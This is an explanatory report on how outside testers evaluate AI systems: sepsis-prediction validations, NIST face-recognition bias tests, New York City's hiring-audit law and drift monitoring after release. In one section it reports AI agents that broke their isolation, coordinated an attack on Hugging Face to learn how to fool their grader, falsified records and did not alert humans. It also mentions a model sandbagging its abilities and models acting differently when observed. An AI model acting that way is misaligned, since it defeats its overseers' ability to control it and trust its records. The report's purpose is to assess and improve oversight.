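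*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported even less favourable results from a later test in two Houston emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The company told researchers that the model's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

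| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visit | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the independent test largely confirmed the vendor's figure. At every site, the new model also outperformed the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the AUC doesn't show that at least 74% of the patients flagged at this threshold won't have sepsis. The study also followed Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the AUC doesn't cover some of the patients who were already ill when they arrived.

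### Why the results differ by hospital and by moment

The mix of patients probably explains part of the difference between hospitals. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUCs and very short visits, and a model can easily give a low score to someone who goes home after a few hours with a sprained ankle. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found this pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham. The revised model's AUC was 0.89 across all 198,494 visits, 68% of which were by emergency patients who went home, and 0.75 among emergency patients who were admitted.

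The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, any of which a vendor could truthfully quote. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study were running slightly different models because of local tuning. An alert threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms.

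Measured accuracy depends even more on which of the model's scores are counted. Most studies judge the model once per patient, by the highest score before sepsis begins. Suppose a patient stays for five days and gets 480 scores. If one score is high on Monday and sepsis begins on Friday, the model gets credit for a correct prediction, although Monday's alert may not have helped the nurses. Another method judges each score separately by whether sepsis follows within a fixed time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* applied both methods to the same data from the revised model. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

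Wong and colleagues also judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within that window. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one true case. The researchers recommend local testing, and silencing repeat alerts for the same patient to reduce the workload.

Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

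### Face recognition across demographic groups

NIST tests face recognition software before most buyers see it. Vendors submit finished algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs, which it doesn't give to the vendors. Vendors therefore can't choose favourable test images, and their results can be compared in a way that results from separate company tests can't.

In the simplest task, the software compares two photographs, calculates how similar they are, and declares a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. A bank that unlocks accounts by face should worry most about false matches, because they could let in a thief, whereas false non-matches lock out the real customer.

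NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares algorithms' false match rates across demographic groups. The agency sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is three in 100,000, then measures the rate separately for groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Both photographs in a pair show people of the same sex, age band and region. The agency then divides the highest group rate by the lowest. If an algorithm's lowest rate were one in 100,000, for young men from Eastern Europe, and its highest were 30 in 100,000, for older women from East Asia, the ratio would be 30.

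The first large demographic study, in 2019, found that most algorithms had gaps of this kind. NIST reported that in one-to-one matching, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable gap in false positives, according to the agency's summary, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019). The result for the algorithm on offer is therefore more useful to a buyer than a general claim that face recognition is or isn't biased.

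A small difference in false match rates between demographic groups can become serious in a search. If police compare a photograph with those of 10,000 other people from the same group, a false match rate of three in 100,000 gives about a 26% chance of at least one false match. If the group's rate is ten times higher, the chance is about 95%. A real search would normally use a stricter threshold, and some search algorithms don't compare the photograph with each person's in turn, so NIST tests searches separately.

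False non-matches depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height can distort the faces of very tall or short people. NIST measures these errors with photographs from airport immigration desks. A shop with worse cameras may have larger gaps than the published ones, so it would need its own test.

Vendors now advertise their test results. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported that in 2022 Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. The figures came from NIST, so a buyer could look them up, unlike IntelliVision's claim to have no racial or gender bias.

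More recent evidence suggests that at least some products have improved. In his slides, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains" in one company's error rates between 2017 and 2026, but also warns about old algorithms that remain in use. In age estimation from faces, a related field, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that demographic gaps were falling in the May 2026 results. NIST's table of demographic gaps in face matching, last updated in March 2025, still gives a separate ratio for each algorithm, so a good result for a vendor's newest product is weak evidence about the one a police force bought in 2018.

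### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The third case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI had been testing on a set of hacking problems. OpenAI (2026) said that month that the agents had wanted the test's solutions, and that "all evidence" suggested they were fixated on solving it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem in the test, but they believed that the grader would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, and the agents' first method would have earned full marks.

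The evidence for this came from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' work. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that they did not have time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's explanation was therefore partly right, but locking away the answers would not have removed the most common motive.

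About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did. Agents had planted false records in at least 96 transcripts. The false records that the investigators noticed were small, obvious experiments, apparently aimed at the grader rather than at people.

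The findings depended heavily on how much data OpenAI supplied. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. They checked for missing transcripts by taking a random sample of the agents' messages and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. The investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages in that set to an agent, and only then discovered that agents had successfully falsified some records. Any auditor who has two independent records of the same events can use this check.

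The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. So they couldn't test whether changing the instructions would change the behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well the company's safeguards and planned repairs worked.

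Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, because people couldn't read all the text in six days. The model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to point out that an action was plainly deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Commenters on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked why the investigators hadn't used another company's model. One called the method "laughably unacceptable" if models really were scheming together, while another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

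Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company admitted that it learned of the breach about a week after it happened, and it described new monitoring and stronger isolation. It did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not verify it, including its claims about better monitoring.

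### Do independent testers agree with one another?

The cleanest way to measure disagreement between testers is to have several teams examine one system with the same access, as in the experiment where three of four teams found a planted objective. Such studies are rare, and most other comparisons mix disagreement between testers with differences in what they tested. For example, outside estimates of the original Epic model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. That range is wider than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's estimates, but the teams studied different patients and used different definitions of sepsis.

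Wong and colleagues removed some of those differences by using one protocol at all four health systems, and the revised model's AUC still varied by 0.10. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the hospitals and their versions of the model. But the choice of method can still change a conclusion. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when someone suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues adjusted for lactate orders differently, and their AUCs fell by at most 0.02. The first result is discouraging for a hospital that wants to know whether the alert gives doctors new information, while the second is fairly reassuring.

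Two teams can also get different results from the same material. OpenAI searched the same 285 transcripts in more detail to find who wrote the same 15 messages, and it identified six authors, twice as many as the investigators had. Both counts were too low to suggest that the transcripts were complete, so the difference didn't affect the decision to supply more.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of the most capable models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objects that random samples of use can't reveal new problems before they occur. Transluce has also found that models behave differently depending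 on who the user appears to be, and are more cautious with those who seem to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average, but two honest testers could get different results because they introduced themselves differently.

NIST avoids these problems in face recognition by testing every algorithm itself. But an error in its photographs or labels would affect every vendor's results, and a buyer would have no figures from a second laboratory to compare them with.

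### Systems that passed and later failed

Outside testers can also approve a bad system. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which someone knew the truth, such as the Gujarat pollution audit experiment and the sandbagging exercise. In the latter, the investigators would have released a model that was hiding its abilities.

Such cases are much harder to identify among commercial AI products. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to mistaken face recognition by March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. But these cases don't show that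 the software had passed an outside test. Establishing that would require knowing which version was in use, at what threshold, and how that version had performed.

Even an accurate test of the software might not have prevented the arrests. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An algorithm with a low false match rate will still produce some false matches. The harm then depends on whether anyone checks them, which NIST's test doesn't cover.

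Testing can also cause failures. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models' hacking skills, had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the models were able to get online. An outside tester therefore needs its own security, particularly if the vendor has switched off a model's safeguards for the test.

### How typical are the published cases?

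An outside test that contradicts a well-known vendor's claims is more likely to be published than one that confirms them. Suppose outsiders test 100 products and find serious problems in ten. If they publish eight of those ten results but only nine of the other 90, almost half of the published tests (8 of 17) will report a serious problem, although only 10% of the tested products had one.

Some independent tests have confirmed vendors' results. The insurers' institute that checked Waymo's crash record found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes as the company had, and Wong and colleagues' AUCs were close to Epic's figures for the revised model. But selection can also hide failures, since vendors can withhold private audits they fail or refuse to be tested at all. Nobody can therefore calculate how often vendors' claims are wrong by counting published disagreements. Selection affects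 NIST's tables less because they list good and bad algorithms together, but they still leave out vendors that chose not to submit one.

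## What have audits required by law or public pledge produced?

If a law made every user of an AI tool publish an audit, bad results would be harder to hide, and outsiders could start to count how often tools fail. New York City's Local Law 144, which has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, has the longest record of any such scheme.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. The city's Department of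 Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The department's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the interview to 40%, the law no longer applies, although a low score can still keep someone from getting the job.

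The auditor calculates impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss large differences among the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

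In the rule's worked example of 2,571 applicants, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could also leave this group out, because the rule allows auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a ratio of 0.79 would have no consequences under it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

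The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### How many employers publish an audit?

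In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Nobody can tell from outside whether these numbers reflect widespread violations of the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may have posted the audit where nobody would look, or may be breaking the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

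Employers also have a reason not to publish their results. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. Publishing nothing costs at most $547,500 a year, by the paper's estimate (365 days at $1,500), and only if the city acts. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain by not publishing. In the 13 distinct reports the students found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about the tools whose results nobody published.

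### What do the published audits show?

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The city keeps no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all of that software.

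| What the researchers found | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date when the employer began using the tool | 86% |

The first row is consistent with the students' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit reported 20 ratios, and each had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 56%. Some low ratios will therefore be due to chance, especially in small groups. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

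The second row shows that auditors disagreed about a simple formula. The rule requires them to divide by the highest group's rate, so a correctly calculated impact ratio can't exceed 1. Some auditors evidently divided by another group's rate, often because they differed on which groups to include. The law requires employers to publish the date in the last row.

Missing data may matter most. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. It also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. To calculate how much such people could change a ratio, Gerchick and colleagues assume that they all belong to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If it selected them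 all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

This method gives a range that extends below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the published audits. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Some audits lacked group information for well over half of applicants, so readers can't tell from those audits whether the tool treats groups similarly.

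If there are too few records from real use, the rule also lets the auditor use test data, as 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group about the same result, so an impact ratio near 1 would not be evidence about the hiring tool.

Auditors may also pool records from several employers. This gives them more data, but an employer can then publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits with identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling could be an innocent explanation, but readers couldn't tell from the audits whether it was the right one.

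Some companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

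The law has nonetheless made public selection rates that employers previously had no duty to publish, and about half of the audits include a result that might justify an investigation. But the audits can't show that a particular employer's tool is fair, and nobody can use them to estimate how many hiring tools in the city are unfair.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they checked the same companies.

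Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have published audits, so neither count covers employers that published no audits.

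The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools during the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's complaint line. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

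Misrouted calls probably don't explain the whole shortage. If three-quarters of all complaints were misrouted and two arrived, people probably tried to complain only about eight times in two years. More basically, applicants may not know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department had largely failed to use it.

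Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. When *Auditing the Audits* came out in June 2025, its researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law.

### What has changed in 2026

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more technical help and stronger reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It would not commit to fully investigating the 17 potential problems the Comptroller had identified, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in stricter enforcement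 because they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. The firm produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over early in the year. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on several areas, including algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The commissioner spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

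New legislation has not changed the audit itself. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint form. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties.

More enforcement staff could lead more employers to publish audits, and better reviews could catch errors such as impossible ratios. But even if Local Law 144 were fully enforced, it would still allow audits to use pooled data and comparisons at the median, and it would still allow employers to use tools with low impact ratios.

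### How do the newer schemes differ?

Two states have regulated AI in hiring without copying the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, HB 3773, that has been in force since January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic such as race. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for covered decisions, but as of June the state had postponed its detailed rules on those notices.

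Connecticut's SB 5, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but replaces the audit with a written notice. The notice must state the tool's name, its purpose, the personal data it analyses and where the data came from. Courts may consider an employer's bias testing in a discrimination case. This gives employers a reason to test, but they could run several tests and mention only the best result.

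The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to vendors. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as a hiring tool, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, the vendor does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, which the vendor usually chooses.

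| Scheme | Who has the duty | What they must meet | Who picks the assessor | What others are told | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | A yearly bias audit, with no pass mark | The employer or vendor | A public summary of the audit, and notices to candidates | Fines for a missing audit or notice, none for a low ratio |
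| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers | A ban on discriminatory effects, and a duty to give notice | No audit required | A notice to employees | A civil rights violation |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Deployers | A duty to give notice | No audit required | A notice to applicants and employees | Using a tool is no defence against a discrimination claim |
| EU AI Act | Mainly vendors | Requirements for high-risk systems | Usually nobody, as the vendor assesses itself | Usually an entry in an EU database | The vendor may not sell the system, and may be fined |

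Illinois forbids discriminatory results from hiring tools, while New York only requires that the results be measured. An applicant in Illinois therefore has a stronger legal claim if a tool discriminates, but may find it harder to learn that it does because Illinois doesn't require anyone to measure the results.

Only New York's scheme has a body of published audits that outsiders have studied. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Self-assessments may improve how vendors test their systems, but buyers should treat them as statements by the vendor, much like answers to a questionnaire.

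In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies publicly pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December. A company could meet that deadline before anyone had tested a model. A useful progress report in January would name each auditor and state the scope of its audit, what access it has and whether it may publish its findings.

Illinois SB 315 and two California measures also deal with outside assessment. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. A registry can help buyers find an auditor or check an auditor's status, but it doesn't produce audits. None of the three measures has yet produced a set of audits to compare with New York's.

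### Is it too early to require audits?

Critics of mandatory audits argue that nobody has agreed what an auditor should measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts much of this, describing reliable evaluations as "notoriously difficult" to construct and finding little agreement about the key risks. In New York, auditors couldn't apply even a one-line formula consistently, which supports the critics. Auditing a claim such as "this model is safe" consistently would be far harder.

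Supporters reply that outside assessment can still reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company lacks. Many of the problems with New York's audits have known remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format that includes the tool's version number, a calculation of how far missing data could change the results, and tests at the cutoffs that employers actually use. They also want published rules for when an auditor may say a tool has passed. They concede that many of their recommendations would be hard to carry out, partly because policymakers would first have to settle open questions about auditing. That makes a narrow audit of hiring tools easier to defend than a general audit of the most capable models.

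There may also be too few auditors. Only 11 organisations produced the 44 New York reports, and three of them produced more than half. Wright and colleagues suggest that some employers may have published nothing because they were still looking for an auditor. The usual reply is that auditors won't train staff for work that nobody has to buy, and Wright and colleagues do credit the law with creating a market for such audits. But if audits are required before there are enough good auditors, weak ones could fill the gap, so a phased start would be safer.

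The third objection is that differing local rules raise costs without improving the evidence. An employer that hires in New York City, Chicago and Hartford will need an audit for the first and different notices for the other two. Supporters can answer that local laws work as experiments, and that New York's has already shown later legislators what to fix. Some of the work also overlaps. Cunningham and Witt, lawyers who advise employers, recommend testing tools for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit.

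The most useful change to New York's law might be a central register of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to file a compliant audit with the city before using a tool. They would also keep old audits online, because some employers had replaced each audit with the next. But an employer that thinks the law doesn't cover its tool still wouldn't file anything. To find out how many employers break the rules, the city would also have to make employers declare which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give the scores.

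## Can monitoring after release show that a system still works?

An audit under New York's law is valid for a year, but the vendor can update the hiring tool the day after the audit, and different people may start to apply. Monitoring could catch both changes. For their NIST report on monitoring, AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 people from companies, universities and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They divided monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operational, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Claims about accuracy depend mainly on functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended.

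The workshops and papers described many gaps in monitoring. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods, good ground truth is scarce, and drift is hard to detect. Companies have little incentive to share incidents, and nobody has settled who should monitor or how often. People who discussed functionality mostly knew what they wanted to measure but not how, while those who discussed compliance tended to know how to measure but not what. One participant said it was unclear what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly. These are the views of workshop participants and people who wrote papers, so they don't show how common each problem is.

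### Have the inputs changed?

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Inputs are easier to monitor because the deployer has them immediately. The usual measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls the PSI the dominant tool in industrial practice.

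To calculate the index, an analyst sorts the inputs into categories and finds each category's share in an earlier period and now. The formula is:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a hospital that uses a sepsis alert sorts its patients by age.

| Age | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 50% | 40% | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
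| 60 to 75 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 75 | 20% | 30% | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The change in share and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel out a fall in another. By custom, an index below 0.1 means little change and one of 0.25 or more means substantial change. Ba calls the range between them "moderate", while *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) calls it "small". The hospital's index is 0.063, so it would do nothing, although the share of patients over 75 has grown by half.

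Ba points out that these cutoffs have no statistical basis, because how large an index chance can produce depends on the number of cases and categories. Two other researchers published a better rule in 2021. It multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. If nothing has changed, the result follows a known distribution, and with three categories it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

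| Patients in each period | Index that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Is 0.063 significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | No |
| 100 | 0.12 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.00012 | Yes |

If a clinic compares 50 patients from one period with 50 from another, the population stability index has about a 29% chance of exceeding 0.1 even if the mix of patients hasn't changed. A large hospital could ignore a real shift because the index stays under 0.1. But a statistically significant shift may be too small to matter. With 100,000 patients in each period, a shift of half a percentage point from the youngest group to the oldest is statistically significant.

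An analyst who tests 100 inputs separately at the 5% level will also get about five false alarms each time, so Ba recommends a correction that limits the expected proportion of alarms that are false. Another problem is that the index is infinite if a category has cases in one period and none in the other.

A change in inputs may also do no harm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) argues that drift matters in practice only if it affects performance, and that a sensible alarm threshold is hard to set from data. The paper compares a threshold set in advance with the one its researchers would have chosen in hindsight. The two matched under three of four definitions of when the drift began.

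More seriously, the index can't detect a change in which answers are correct. Suppose the hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, and the next 10,000 patients are exactly like the last 10,000. The alert fires for 2,000 of them, as before. It caught 400 of 500 cases (80%) under the old definition, but catches 420 of 600 (70%) under the new one. The index is zero for every input, and would also be zero for the alert's outputs, because only the correct answers have changed.

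### Are the answers still right?

To detect that kind of drift, the hospital needs ground truth, which usually arrives late. Specialists may take weeks to review charts, and an employer may need a year to find out whether a new hire is any good. Meanwhile, the system can keep making the same mistakes.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and argues for tests that need few expert labels and have stated error rates.

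Reviewing a random sample reduces the work, but the sample has to include patients for whom the alert didn't fire, or the review won't find any missed cases. Suppose specialists confirm 400 sepsis cases among the 2,000 flagged patients, then review 400 of the other 8,000 charts and find five missed cases. That suggests about 100 missed cases in all and a detection rate of 80%. But the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 63% to 92%, so the hospital would need many more reviews to notice a drop to 70%.

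Chatbots produce too many replies for people to review, so companies often use another AI model as a judge. But the judge can change as well as the chatbot. If the judge flagged 5% of replies in January and 8% in June, the chatbot may have become worse or the judge stricter. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) suggests giving the judge a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its verdicts on these cases change, the judge has changed. Consistent verdicts don't show that it is reliable on recent cases, so clinicians need to review those too, including replies that the judge rejected.

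Analysts can also estimate accuracy before they know the correct answers by averaging the system's confidence scores, if those scores are well calibrated. A tool that reports 90% confidence on 600 cases and 60% on another 400 should be right about 780 times out of 1,000. This method is useful when the inputs change, because the average falls if difficult cases become more common. It fails when the correct answers change for the same inputs, as with the hospital's new definition of sepsis, because the confidence scores stay the same.

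Comparing two systems can also reveal errors. If they disagree on 10% of cases, and each case has one correct answer, at least one system is wrong on 5% or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may make the same mistake.

### Checking repeatedly without constant false alarms

Monitoring means repeating a test, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital checks every week for a drop in accuracy, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing is wrong is about 93%. After several false alarms, staff may start to ignore the alarm.

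Sequential tests take the repetition into account. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the hospital can accept an alert that misses 20% of sepsis cases but not one that misses 40%. For each confirmed case, the hospital adds 0.7 to a running total if the alert missed it and subtracts 0.3 if the alert caught it. The total never goes below zero. At a miss rate of 20%, these changes average −0.1 per case, so the total tends to stay low. At 40%, they average +0.1, so the total tends to rise.

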